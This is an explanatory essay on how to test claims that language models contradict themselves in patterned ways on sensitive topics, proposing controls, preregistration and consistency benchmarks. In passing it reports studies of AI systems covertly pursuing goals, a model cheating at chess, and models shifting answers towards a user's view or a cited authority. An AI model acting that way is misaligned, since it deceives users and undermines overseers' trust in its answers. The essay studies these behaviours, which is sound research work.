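# How to test claims that language models hold structured epistemic inconsistencies

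## What the claim says and what it takes for granted

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, over a very large body of text. To turn the network into a chat system like ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, they usually train it further on human ratings of its answers, a stage called fine-tuning. The system answers questions on almost any subject, and some of its answers contradict others. Some writers claim that these contradictions follow a pattern rather than occurring at random. They say that on certain sensitive topics, a model will accept the facts and reject what follows from them.

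### Two versions of the claim

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who live under required beliefs usually cope by adopting strong prior opinions in favour of those beliefs and not thinking much about related topics. He thinks this works tolerably well for someone with narrow expertise but should work badly for a language model, which has learned details about a vast range of topics, must give opinions on them at length, and is less able than a person to think one thing and say another. Hanson concludes that models face strong pressure to conform to elite consensus even though they have learned far more of the details that undermine it. He compares them to Winston in Orwell's *1984*, whom the state breaks until he honestly accepts that 2+2=5.

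In *LLM-judged policy debates*, Hanson makes a more specific version of the claim, limited to public policy. He says models usually answer simple policy questions with the conventional wisdom. They also contain most of the expert details that conflict with it, but they don't detect the conflict until someone points it out. Even then, they don't usually revise their main view.

In *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman describes a different failure, in which a model can derive a conclusion step by step, and even state it, but cannot then use it as a premise for further reasoning. His evidence comes from conversations on two subjects.

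One was Iran. On the day the United States and Israel struck Iran and Iran fired missiles at American installations in the Gulf states, Hoffman asked Claude about the retaliation. Claude's analysis suggested that the targets were military and that the civilian damage was consistent with falling interceptor debris and inaccurate missiles. He reports that when that conclusion was relevant as background, Claude instead produced an unsupported claim and a paragraph of filler. Grok did worse, both affirming and denying for roughly ten turns that the targets were exclusively military. ChatGPT immediately gave the answer that the other two reached only after he pressed them.

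The other subject was chicken, for which the familiar American guideline is 165°F. How many bacteria heat kills depends on both temperature and time, so a lower temperature held for longer can kill just as many. Hoffman gave ChatGPT the US Department of Agriculture's time and temperature data and found that it still had trouble recommending anything below 165°F. When he walked it through the arithmetic, it concluded that 145°F was safe with a threefold margin, but it drifted back towards 160–165°F with each new turn unless he kept referring it back to the analysis.

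The accompanying summary offers one theory for both cases. It claims that institutional narratives divide the world into one rule-breaker and many others who merely follow the rules, and that models fail where their own reasoning would spread responsibility more evenly. In the Iran case, spreading it more evenly would mean treating the American decision to strike and the Gulf states' decision to host bases as choices too. In the cooking case, it would mean treating 165°F as a threshold that an agency chose for its own reasons.

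### How much evidence there is

Hanson and Hoffman offer very little evidence. Hanson gives an analogy and some general observations, but no list of questions or count of answers. Hoffman's investigation, which he calls informal, consists of a few conversations. He does not report how many other topics he tried or how often models handled them without trouble.

Claude wrote the summary that contains the theory, and Hoffman had fresh instances of Claude criticise the drafts, so one system supplied some of the behaviour, the diagnosis and the review. Hoffman rightly says that he cites the models as experimental subjects and not as authorities, even about themselves, but the summary's causal explanation has no support beyond their authority. ChatGPT's ready answer on Iran counts against that explanation. The summary attributes the answer to "noise-reduction measures" but gives no evidence that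 these measures exist.

Hoffman notes that he began all three Iran conversations under the impression that Iran was deliberately hitting civilian targets, so if he primed the models at all, he probably primed them towards that view and away from the one they ended up defending. He seems to intend this as reassurance, which it is for the final answers, but less so for the wavering. A model that leans towards its user's apparent opinion while its own analysis supports the opposite view would waver in much the same way, with no taboo involved. Also, the passage in the Claude conversation that struck him as a glitch was about whether the American build-up had helped the Iranian regime put down protesters, and connecting that with where the missiles were going takes some interpretation.

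The chicken case has a different weakness, because it pairs a statement of fact (145°F for long enough kills the bacteria) with advice (cook it to 165°F). Someone who thinks home cooks misread thermometers can give both without contradiction.

None of this makes the claim false. The observations are the kind that start an investigation, and several explanations fit them equally well.

### Consistency, accuracy, calibration and coherence

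Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish these four words. Answers are consistent when they could all be true at once. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case of inconsistency: believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. An answer is accurate when it matches the world. "Penguins can fly" is inaccurate, even if a model repeats it every time.

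Calibration and coherence apply to answers given as probabilities. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. It is coherent when a set of its stated probabilities follows the rules of probability. A model that gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain tomorrow is incoherent, and we can tell this without knowing whether it will rain, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

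A model can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose it assigns a probability of 95% to each of a hundred claims and 5% to each of their negations, but only seventy-five of the claims are true. Each pair adds up to 100%, so the model passes that test of coherence, but it is badly overconfident.

Coherence is the most important property for Hanson's kind of claim, because an investigator can check it without knowing who is right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example that no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Similarly, an investigator who doesn't know whether the consensus on a disputed policy is correct can still check whether a model's answers about that policy are coherent.

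Suppose a model agrees that cooking at 145°F for a certain time kills as many bacteria as cooking to 165°F, but denies that the two methods protect equally well against bacteria. These answers are contradictory. If the contradiction disappears when someone rephrases the questions, it was rewording noise, which is variation caused by changes in wording that don't change the meaning. If it remains, it is a persistent inconsistency. It is a structured inconsistency only if it also occurs where some stated feature of the topic or context predicts it. For instance, someone might predict that the contradiction will appear where an official rule fixes a number, but not for an industrial glue that also cures more slowly at lower temperatures. A model that contradicted itself about the glue too would just be bad at reasoning about how time and temperature trade off.

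By this standard, Hoffman's conversations document contradictory answers and some persistence within a conversation. The pattern was identified afterwards from the same conversations, so they cannot also be used to test it.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Both claims describe models in mental terms, as systems that "know" details and fail to update their views. Philosophers disagree about whether such terms apply to language models at all, and the answer affects what a contradiction would show.

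Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief inside the network. Their method of choice is the probe, a separate small model that takes the network's internal activations as input and tries to read off whether the network treats a sentence as true. They propose four criteria that such an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

- Accuracy: on settled questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, what the probe reads off should mostly be true.
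- Coherence: the readings should be logically consistent or obey the probability axioms, at least roughly, and should survive a rephrasing that keeps the meaning. They should also extend to combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same representation, read in the same way, should work for cities, numbers and people's characters alike.
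- Use: the model should actually draw on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can check this by altering the activations and seeing whether the answers get worse.

All four come in degrees, and none is enough alone. One earlier set of probes scored above 80% on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had not found truth. Coherence alone is also too weak, since many things other than belief satisfy it. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being believed by most Westerners. This is a problem for testing Hanson's claim, because a model could coherently track majority opinion and appear to be reporting its own view.

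The criteria also help distinguish the two claims. Hanson describes a failure of coherence concentrated in certain domains. Hoffman's report reads more like a failure of use, in which the conclusion appears in the text but doesn't affect what follows.

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. They do not require an internal representation, so their view suits people who can see only a model's answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this statement of the view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar approach, the "intentional stance", and explains that it is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals because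 a change in the surrounding text easily changes what a model seems to believe, and because models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

That raises the question of who holds the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a fixed set of weights, from the instance, which is the model together with the text in its context window. If two separate conversations produce contradictory answers, the answers come from two instances. These instances share weights and probably most of their beliefs, but it takes a further argument to show that a single believer holds contradictory beliefs.

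"Knowing" is also ambiguous. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes information that a system contains, which an examiner could in principle recover from its internal states, from information that actually shapes which conclusions the system reaches and keeps. The model surely contains Hanson's awkward details, since it supplies them when a user asks, but they may not have influenced its answer about the policy. If they did not, the model failed to use information it had, as people often do, which is a milder fault than holding two conflicting beliefs.

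A conflict also does not show which side is mistaken. Agolli points out that when an agent's conclusions clash with its assessment of its own reasoning, a designer cannot tell from the clash alone which of the two to repair. Hanson's version assumes that the details are right and the consensus is wrong. But a policy can have many true facts against it and still be right on balance. A model that accepts the facts and endorses the policy contradicts itself only if the facts rule the policy out, or lower the probability that it is right by more than the model allows for.

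### Whether the answers measure beliefs at all

Even if models have degrees of belief, or credences, the usual ways of measuring them may measure something else. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that this is a serious possibility. They think it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they review the three common methods of inferring a model's beliefs, known as elicitation.

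The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. But a model samples each word from a probability distribution, so any single report is one of several it could have given.

An investigator can ask the question a hundred times instead and count the answers. But the counts depend on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The network gives each possible next token *k* (a word or piece of a word) a raw score *x*ₖ, and the temperature *T* governs how the scores turn into probabilities:

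*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

A model that can only answer Yes or No, and assigns them scores of 2 and 1, answers Yes 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so its confidence, if it has any, presumably is too. Keeling and Street accept that it is sensible to use the temperature that developers used in training, typically 1, and a sampling method that leaves out no tokens. But they see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal credences.

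The last method reads probabilities directly from the network. These are probabilities of tokens, so they have to be converted into credences in propositions. One conversion adds up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" and divides by the total for all the yes-words and no-words. This leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. The result also changes when "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

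That last observation complicates attempts to demonstrate inconsistency. Keeling and Street count a shift between equivalent questions as a reason to doubt that the method measures the model's credence, but a proponent of Hanson's view might count the same shift as evidence of a divided mind. The shift alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. Keeling and Street's argument applies most strongly to single prompts. Smolin and Wilder respond to a similar worry by treating belief as a hidden quantity and many different answers as noisy evidence of it.

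### When contradiction counts against belief

Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the less coherent a candidate representation is, the less sense it makes to call it a belief. They point out that Donald Davidson and David Lewis went further and made coherence a precondition for attributing any beliefs. This is awkward for proponents of the claim, because each further contradiction that adds to the evidence that something is wrong with the model's answers also weakens the case that the model has beliefs that could conflict.

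Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational and being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of rationality that apply to them, whereas a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. A model that contradicted itself on every subject would be closer to arational than irrational.

They also argue that a network trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world, because its internal states are judged by how well they fit the data rather than by whether they are true. Fine-tuning can change that if raters reward truthfulness, but raters can also reward agreeable or conventional answers. On this view, the training that first makes it reasonable to speak of a model's beliefs is also an obvious source of pressure to conform.

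People are incoherent too, as Smolin and Wilder remark, but we still attribute beliefs to them because most of what they say and do is consistent. Similarly, a claim of structured inconsistency requires the model to be coherent on most subjects and inconsistent in the places the claim names. A proponent therefore has to show both, because a list of contradictions is not enough without coherent answers to compare it to. Someone who distrusts all talk of belief can still make this comparison, since the definition of structured inconsistency refers only to answers.

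### Rival explanations

Even a clear contrast between sensitive and ordinary topics could have other causes. The questions may be ambiguous, so that the model answered two different questions without contradicting itself. Random variation from sampling or wording may produce contradictions that would not recur on a second attempt. The model may be miscalibrated in ways unrelated to how sensitive a topic is. It may be reporting the consensus of the public or of experts, which can differ from its own estimate. It may be yielding to social pressure from the user, or showing caution that its developer trained into it for subjects like war and food safety. Or the model may have no single belief about the subject and may simply respond differently to different prompts.

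## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Anyone who questions a chat system for long enough will find a contradiction, and at least one of the rival explanations will usually fit it. A claim about the pattern of these contradictions is testable only if researchers state in advance where they should occur, what direction they should take, and what result would count against the claim.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how research on ape sign language went wrong by leaving this out. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who had taught apes to sign reported the most impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had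 been unknowingly cueing them.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis (the uninteresting explanation that a result has to rule out), because randomness makes every model imperfect. They were writing about the claim that AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, but the argument also applies to contradictions. Here, the null hypothesis is that a model contradicts itself about equally often on any subject of similar difficulty.

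### How psychologists tested people

Psychologists had trouble showing even that people hold inconsistent beliefs. Sommer and Lombrozo review the earlier evidence in *Do Whales Have Hair?* and find it inadequate. People give different answers when asked twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, but those answers are guesses. One well-known study found a correlation between believing that Princess Diana was murdered and believing that she faked her death, but later work traced it almost entirely to people who rejected both claims.

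The two Princeton researchers therefore set three conditions. The same person must give both answers with no chance to learn anything in between, the answers must be beliefs, not guesses, and the person must acknowledge the conflict.

In their first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one set of three questions, such as:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

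Half the sets used that order, so that people committed to an answer about whales before anything reminded them of mammals, and the other half used the reverse order. In the order shown, 20.5% of people answered inconsistently, compared with 8% in the reverse order, even though "I don't know" always counted as consistent. When people then saw their three answers side by side, those who had been inconsistent were much more likely than the others to revise them.

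The second experiment, with 274 people, checked whether those who contradicted themselves had merely changed their reading of a question. It added deliberately ambiguous sets, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks considered ducks?" Someone who answers yes, no and yes probably took "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck. The ambiguous sets produced contradictory answers 37.7% of the time, and sets like the one about whales did so 21.9% of the time. But among people who contradicted themselves, only 8% blamed their own answers when the set was ambiguous, compared with 42% for the other sets.

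8% of participants met all the conditions. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate, but it is still striking that nearly two thirds of the apparent inconsistencies on the unambiguous sets did not qualify.

People can be confused about a topic, such as whales, without having a motive to be. Sommer and Lombrozo think that inconsistency is the default, since no one can check every belief against every other, and that people reconcile only the beliefs they have in mind at the same time. If models are similar, a contradiction on a sensitive topic is not by itself evidence of a taboo.

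Most of this design also works for models, including the reversed order and the deliberately ambiguous comparison sets. The question about blame works badly, because the tester has no better reason to trust a model's explanation of why it contradicted itself than to trust the contradictory answers.

### What to fix before asking anything

The tester has to write down the propositions, the logical relation between them, the feature that predicts contradiction, the control items, the direction of the error, and what is supposed to hold the belief.

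For the whale questions, the relation is deductive. If all mammals have hair and whales are mammals, then whales have hair. On disputed subjects, the relation will more often be a rule of probability. In both cases, it must hold regardless of a person's politics.

A person must be able to recognise the predictive feature in a question without seeing the answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, measured how similar the model's visible reasoning was to its final answer on several groups of sensitive topics and on a baseline group. Three groups differed significantly from the baseline (COVID-19 and public health, social issues and rights, and environment and rural issues), but politics did not. A prediction that "political topics" would show a difference would therefore have failed, yet someone who had already seen the results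 could easily describe the three groups as politically sensitive. Low similarity between the reasoning and the answer also does not necessarily mean that they contradict each other.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) offer a good model for control items in *Assertion and Belief*. They studied sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which may be true but nobody can sensibly assert. They built such sentences from 200 propositions and matched each with a coherent sentence ("..., but that's okay") and a plain contradiction ("..., but it isn't"). They asked each question in five wordings, then changed one thing at a time.

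The models still rejected the odd sentence when it was reworded with the same meaning, so they had not simply memorised a bad string of words. In the next test, the wording stayed the same, but the speaker, Robin, was now reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, acceptance of the odd sentence rose by 53 points on average. Acceptance rose by only 6 points for the coherent sentence and fell by 4 for an equally odd sentence that was not on the worksheet. Without those two comparisons, the classroom setting alone might have explained the rise.

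The direction of the error matters because random errors have no consistent direction. If a model contradicts itself on twenty independent items and each contradiction is equally likely to lean towards the official view or away from it, fifteen or more will lean towards it only about 2% of the time. A general habit, such as agreeing with whatever the question says, could also produce a lopsided count, so the control items should be just as likely to trigger that habit.

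### Who holds the belief

Two answers count as a pair only if the same entity holds both beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the belief-like states we encounter in language models belong to virtual entities tied to conversation threads, not to the abstract model or the hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, one of his reasons is that the same model behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit it. If he is right, contradictory answers from two separate conversations do not count as a pair.

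Beckmann and Butlin also favour the single conversation over the model or the hardware, but they think two views based on personas are serious rivals. A persona is a character that a model adopts through its training or context. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one account in which the training that follows text prediction selects and refines a single persona, the helpful Assistant, with its own goals, beliefs and values.

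These views make different predictions. A contradiction that belongs to the weights should appear in separate conversations and under most personas. One that belongs to the Assistant should also appear in separate conversations, but change when the model plays someone else. To test for a contradiction within one instance, the tester has to get both answers in the same conversation. The model can then read its first answer before it gives the second, so the tester also has to vary the order of the questions.

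### Hanson's claim as a prediction

In Hanson's case the propositions are a verdict on a policy and the details that bear on it. Take an invented example. Let *A* be "licensing hairdressers makes customers safer" and *D* be "injuries are just as common where hairdressers need a licence as where they don't". The tester asks for the probability of *A*, the probability of *D*, and the probability of *A* supposing first that *D* is true and then that it is false. These have to satisfy

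*P*(*A*) = *P*(*A* | *D*) × *P*(*D*) + *P*(*A* | not *D*) × *P*(not *D*)

Suppose the model gives *D* a probability of 80%, and gives *A* 20% if *D* is true and 70% if *D* is false. Together these imply 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 30%, for *A*. If the model answers 75% when asked directly, its four answers are inconsistent, and the residual, the gap between the direct answer and the implied one, is 45 points in favour of licensing.

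If Hanson's claim is right, the residual should lean towards the consensus and grow with the conflict between the consensus and the details. If it stays flat as the conflict increases, or rises just as steeply on control topics, the claim is wrong. Good controls would be subjects, such as stretching before a run, where the usual advice also clashes with specialist detail but nobody minds if you say so.

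The conflict score has to be measured independently of the model's implied answer, for example by specialists who rate each policy without seeing what the model said. If the score is instead the distance between the consensus and the implied answer, then the implied answer is part of both the score and the residual. Any random error in it pushes both the same way, so the predicted slope appears even if there is no real relationship between them.

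The tester must also specify whose consensus the claim refers to. Hanson means the consensus of elites, and a tester should say which elites before looking at the results. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared relationship advice from four models with the comments of Reddit users. The models departed furthest from the users' consensus where it was strongest, including on 153 posts where at least 70% of qualifying comments leaned towards leaving the partner. This compares models with people, so it does not test for inconsistency.

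A test like the whale experiment could check Hanson's further point, that models rarely revise their view when someone points out the conflict. If models merely fail to recall the details, asking about the details first should shrink the residual on policies about as much as on the controls. If Hanson is right, much more of it should remain on the policies than on the controls. He blames pressures that act on the whole model, so the pattern should also recur in separate conversations, at least for the default Assistant.

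### Hoffman's claim as a prediction

Hoffman claims that models cannot build on certain conclusions they have derived. In his published summary, he commits to two predictions that help a tester. Models should be able to handle analysis that leaves the blame on one culprit, such as an engineering study of the threat from Iranian missiles. And the trouble should be more than a default to common phrasings.

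For example, an official report might blame a speeding driver for a crash at a junction. Over four turns, the model works through skid marks, sight lines and the timing of the traffic lights. In one version, the measurements confirm that the driver alone was at fault. In another, which differs only in a few numbers, they show that the town's overgrown hedge and badly timed lights contributed as much as the driver did. A neutral version takes the same number of steps to show that a glue needs longer to set in a cold workshop than its label indicates.

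Each time, after the model states its conclusion, the tester asks a question that depends on the conclusion without repeating it, such as how to prevent another crash or when to take off the clamps. The tester counts how often the model answers from the official report or the label instead of its own conclusion. If Hoffman's claim is right, this will happen more often when the conclusion spreads responsibility than in either of the other versions. If the rates are about the same, the claim has failed. The glue label is a familiar printed default with no one to blame, so including it lets the tester distinguish a taboo from a habit of repeating official numbers.

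Some reversions are likely even in the neutral version. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 models writing, planning and coding tasks in which the user made an ambiguous request and later clarified it. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first, although both versions contained equivalent information. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as strong in coding as in writing, even though coding interfaces are not a taboo subject. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same Gemini model did the grading and the models were dropping a user's correction rather than a conclusion of their own.

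The neutral derivation also has to be as long as the others, because the length of a conversation can affect how well a model follows instructions. In *StateWise* (2026), a small Llama model followed 88.7% of the instructions in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth.

A tester could also delete the model's derivation from the conversation and have the user state the conclusion instead. If the reversions then stop, the model's earlier text was probably contributing to them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers found 15 models did much worse on maths word problems when the details arrived a few at a time. Performance partly recovered when the model's own past replies were removed from the conversation.

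People who have not seen the answers should decide which conclusions spread responsibility. The chicken example shows why, since seeing a cooking temperature as a question of blame takes some effort. The tester should also report how often the model never reached the conclusion, because those conversations are left out of the count, perhaps at different rates in the groups being compared. The bearer here is the instance, since the conclusion exists only in that conversation.

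### When different answers are not contradictory

Context can make two different answers right, as when a model gives a home cook and a food scientist different temperatures for chicken.

*Position*, a paper by Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defends this kind of variation in moral matters. It distinguishes six notions of moral consistency and argues that violating each one is sometimes justified and even desirable. It holds that good reasons can override the norm of consistency, provided the model makes those reasons visible, and that benchmarks that treat consistency as an unqualified good are misguided.

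*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) put moral scenarios to GPT, Mistral and Llama models, turned the answers into logical statements, and interpreted contradictions among them as "epistemic instability", including contradictions within a single school of ethics. Holding the school fixed removes one good reason for the answers to differ, but two closely related cases may still differ in a detail that justifies different answers.

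Fewer reasons can justify different answers to a factual question. The number of bacteria that survive does not depend on who is asking, so a change of audience can justify different advice but not a different estimate. New evidence can justify a change in either. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' beliefs shift as context builds up, but a reasonable reader would also make some changes of that kind after reading a good argument. The tester therefore needs to provide the same evidence in both contexts and list beforehand the reasons that would excuse a difference.

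A model's stated reason can also be tested. If a model recommends 165°F and gives unreliable home thermometers as its reason, the recommended temperature should drop when the user has a calibrated one. If it doesn't, unreliable thermometers were probably not the reason.

### Five criteria

A claim of structured inconsistency should meet all five conditions. Failing any one refutes the claim, at least as the tester wrote it.

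1. The contradiction survives rewording and disambiguation. The tester asks each question in several equivalent forms and spells out any term that two readers could take differently. If the contradiction then disappears, it was rewording noise or came from an ambiguous question.

2. One recalibration, learned on the control items, does not remove it. A recalibration is a rule for correcting stated probabilities, such as treating every 95% as 75% because that is how often such statements prove true. If the rule that fits the control items also removes the residuals on the target items, the model was just overconfident everywhere. There has to be a single rule, because a separate one for each topic could absorb any pattern.

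3. It is larger on target items than on control items. If matched controls show as much contradiction, the claim fails, however striking the examples. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control of this kind for their own subject: tell a model to recommend one dessert, tell it that another is better, and see whether it wavers as much as it does in a sinister scenario.

4. It does not reduce to consensus reports or to yielding to pressure. The claim fails if the answers become coherent once the questions clearly ask for the model's own estimate and not for what most experts think. It also fails if the contradiction appears only after the user hints at a view or cites an authority. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models follow an endorsed answer more often as the endorser's stated expertise rises, and that they were most susceptible in mathematics, which is hardly a taboo subject. This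 criterion does not exclude pressure during training, which is part of Hanson's explanation.

5. The pattern is predicted on new items and new models. The claim fails if the contradictions do not recur on fresh questions, ideally written by someone else, or on a model that the tester had no chance to try beforehand.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed that researchers publish their complete plan and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. One was to detect AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed were all written by humans. In that task, 73.9% of the set-ups that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next, compared with 72.7% in the other task. Six of seven failed in a run they had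 registered in advance.

A real inconsistency might also disappear in the next model because its developer fixed it. So its absence there refutes a general claim about language models, like Hanson's, but does not show that the earlier finding was mistaken.

### How a claim escapes refutation

The easiest way to protect a claim is to run many tests and report only the best one. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the system prompt, the content of the question and other features. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked versions in which three different models all showed the human bias, and their agreement would have looked like a robustness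 check.

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. It covers the exact model versions, the full prompts, the rules for excluding answers, the threshold for success, and how many prompts and models the researcher tried in pilot runs. The rule for refusals deserves particular care because models refuse more often on sensitive topics, so dropping refusals may hide the effect and counting them as contradictions may make one appear where there is none.

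Vaccaro argues for preregistration even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because people can then easily search for a favourable result without anyone noticing. Some economists doubt that it is much use for such experiments. A harder objection is that someone could do the search first and then preregister the experiment that gave the best result. Disclosing the pilot runs helps only if the researcher is honest. Waiting to test the claim on a model that does not yet exist, as Thomas and colleagues recommend, works better because no one can run experiments on that model before registering.

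A claim also can't fail if its proponents can count every result as support. Suppose a model gives coherent answers on all the sensitive topics, and a proponent says that it has learned to hide its contradictions. Coherent and incoherent answers would then both support the claim. Summerfield and colleagues found a similar problem in a study of models cheating at chess. The study counted any unexpected move as a hack, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might just have been playing badly.

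In places, Hoffman's investigation interprets responses in ways that make its claim harder to disprove. It counted Claude's hedging while describing the pattern as another instance of the pattern. When ChatGPT answered readily, the summary attributed this to measures that nobody had observed.

A model might really conceal its contradictions, but the claim that it does needs its own prediction. The proponent could predict, for example, that the contradictions will return when the same facts appear under fictional names, and accept that the prediction failed if they don't. The explanation of ChatGPT's success already includes such a prediction, which is that the same measures make ChatGPT less responsive to analysis of its own reasoning when it gets stuck on other topics. Anyone could test this by comparing the three models.

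Sceptics can cheat in the same way, by inventing a new reading of the question after seeing the answers. They could explain away almost any contradiction like this. A critic who suspects ambiguity should have to name the two readings beforehand and write a question that distinguishes them.

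## Choosing questions whose answers must agree: the consistency benchmarks

After writing down a prediction, a tester needs questions whose answers constrain one another. Researchers have built many such question sets, but mostly to give each model an overall score. A claim of structured inconsistency is about where the conflicts between answers occur.

Most of these benchmarks use one of six relations. Hoffman's chicken can illustrate all of them:

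- Paraphrase: "Is chicken safe after ten minutes at 145°F?" and "Does ten minutes at 145°F make chicken safe?" should get the same answer.
- Negation: a model that says yes to "Is chicken safe after ten minutes at 145°F?" should say no to "Is chicken unsafe after ten minutes at 145°F?"
- Implication: a model may accept that ten minutes at 145°F kills as many bacteria as a moment at 165°F, and that methods which kill equally many bacteria protect equally well against them. It should then accept that these two methods protect equally well.
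- Transitivity: if chicken needs longer at 140°F than at 145°F, and longer at 145°F than at 150°F, it needs longer at 140°F than at 150°F.
- Producing and judging: a model that writes down a safe time and temperature should judge them safe when someone shows them to it.
- Before and after: a model that calls the chicken safe should still do so twenty turns later, if nobody has offered new evidence.

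These relations can be checked with plain answers such as yes and no. When the answers are probabilities, other checks are possible, such as whether a bettor could use the inconsistency between them to guarantee a profit.

### The same question asked twice

Paraphrase tests go back to the models that came before chatbots. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a set of facts each written as several fill-in-the-blank sentences, and found that models often gave different answers when the wording changed. Those models, such as BERT, could complete a sentence but not hold a conversation, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

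If an answer changes with the wording, either the answer is unstable or the new wording means something slightly different. The latter is a real danger when another language model writes the paraphrases. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoided it by leaving the question alone and putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for instance, they remarked that artists can release an EP in any year. They collected 30 answers to the bare question and 30 with such sentences in front, and scored how close the two sets of answers were:

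*C3* = 1 − *D*(answers without the extra sentence, answers with it)

*D* is a distance that runs from 0 to 1, so a score of 1 means that the extra sentences made no difference.

Stable answers were more likely to be right. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time, averaged over 16 models. Scoring answers by how often they agreed gave 79% when the question was repeated and 77% when it was paraphrased. On high-school statistics questions, the figure for the new score was only 60%, where chance is 50%. One reason may be that the models gave stable but wrong answers to many of these questions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to shared misconceptions.

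Tests that paraphrase a question or add harmless sentences to it cannot detect the contradiction Hanson describes, because they only compare answers to versions of the same question. A model that always accepts the evidence against a policy but always endorses the policy anyway would pass, since its answer to each question stays the same. These tests are useful later, for checking that a contradiction persists when the wording or context changes.

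### A claim and its opposite

Negation is the easiest relation to use, since every statement has an opposite. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) describes a way to put a statement *E* and its negation to a model as separate questions and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the answer "True":

*w* = (*p*(True for *E*) − *p*(True for not *E*)) / (*p*(True for *E*) + *p*(True for not *E*))

The result is 1 if the model accepts only the statement and −1 if it accepts only the negation. But it is 0 whether the model gives each 50%, which is consistent, or 90%, which is a contradiction. That may not matter for the formula's original purpose of measuring how strongly a model believes something, but a tester looking for contradictions should report the two answers separately.

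A model that answers yes to both a question and its negation may just tend to agree. That tendency will rarely make it answer no to both, so it helps to count the two kinds of contradiction separately.

### A claim and what follows from it

A model violates implication when it accepts *A*, accepts that *A* implies *B*, and rejects *B*. Among violations of the six relations, this is the closest to what Hanson and Hoffman describe, because the model has the facts but rejects the conclusion.

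Two early projects used implication to correct models' answers. BeliefBank (2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers about plants and animals, checked them against rules such as "if it is a dog, it is an animal", and flipped the answers that fitted worst with the rest. ConCoRD (2022) had a model propose several answers to each question, used a second model to judge which answers contradicted one another, and chose the combination that fitted best. Both methods could make a set of answers more consistent and more accurate, but someone testing for inconsistency needs to see the contradictions before they are corrected.

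*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) scores an item only if the model accepts both *A* and "if *A* then *B*". Any such test needs this condition, because otherwise a tester might blame a model for ignoring a consequence it never accepted. But on a sensitive topic, a model may reject the link between *A* and *B* more often, perhaps to avoid the conclusion, and the test then excludes those items. A large difference between target and control topics in how many items are excluded would be interesting in itself, though it would not be a contradiction.

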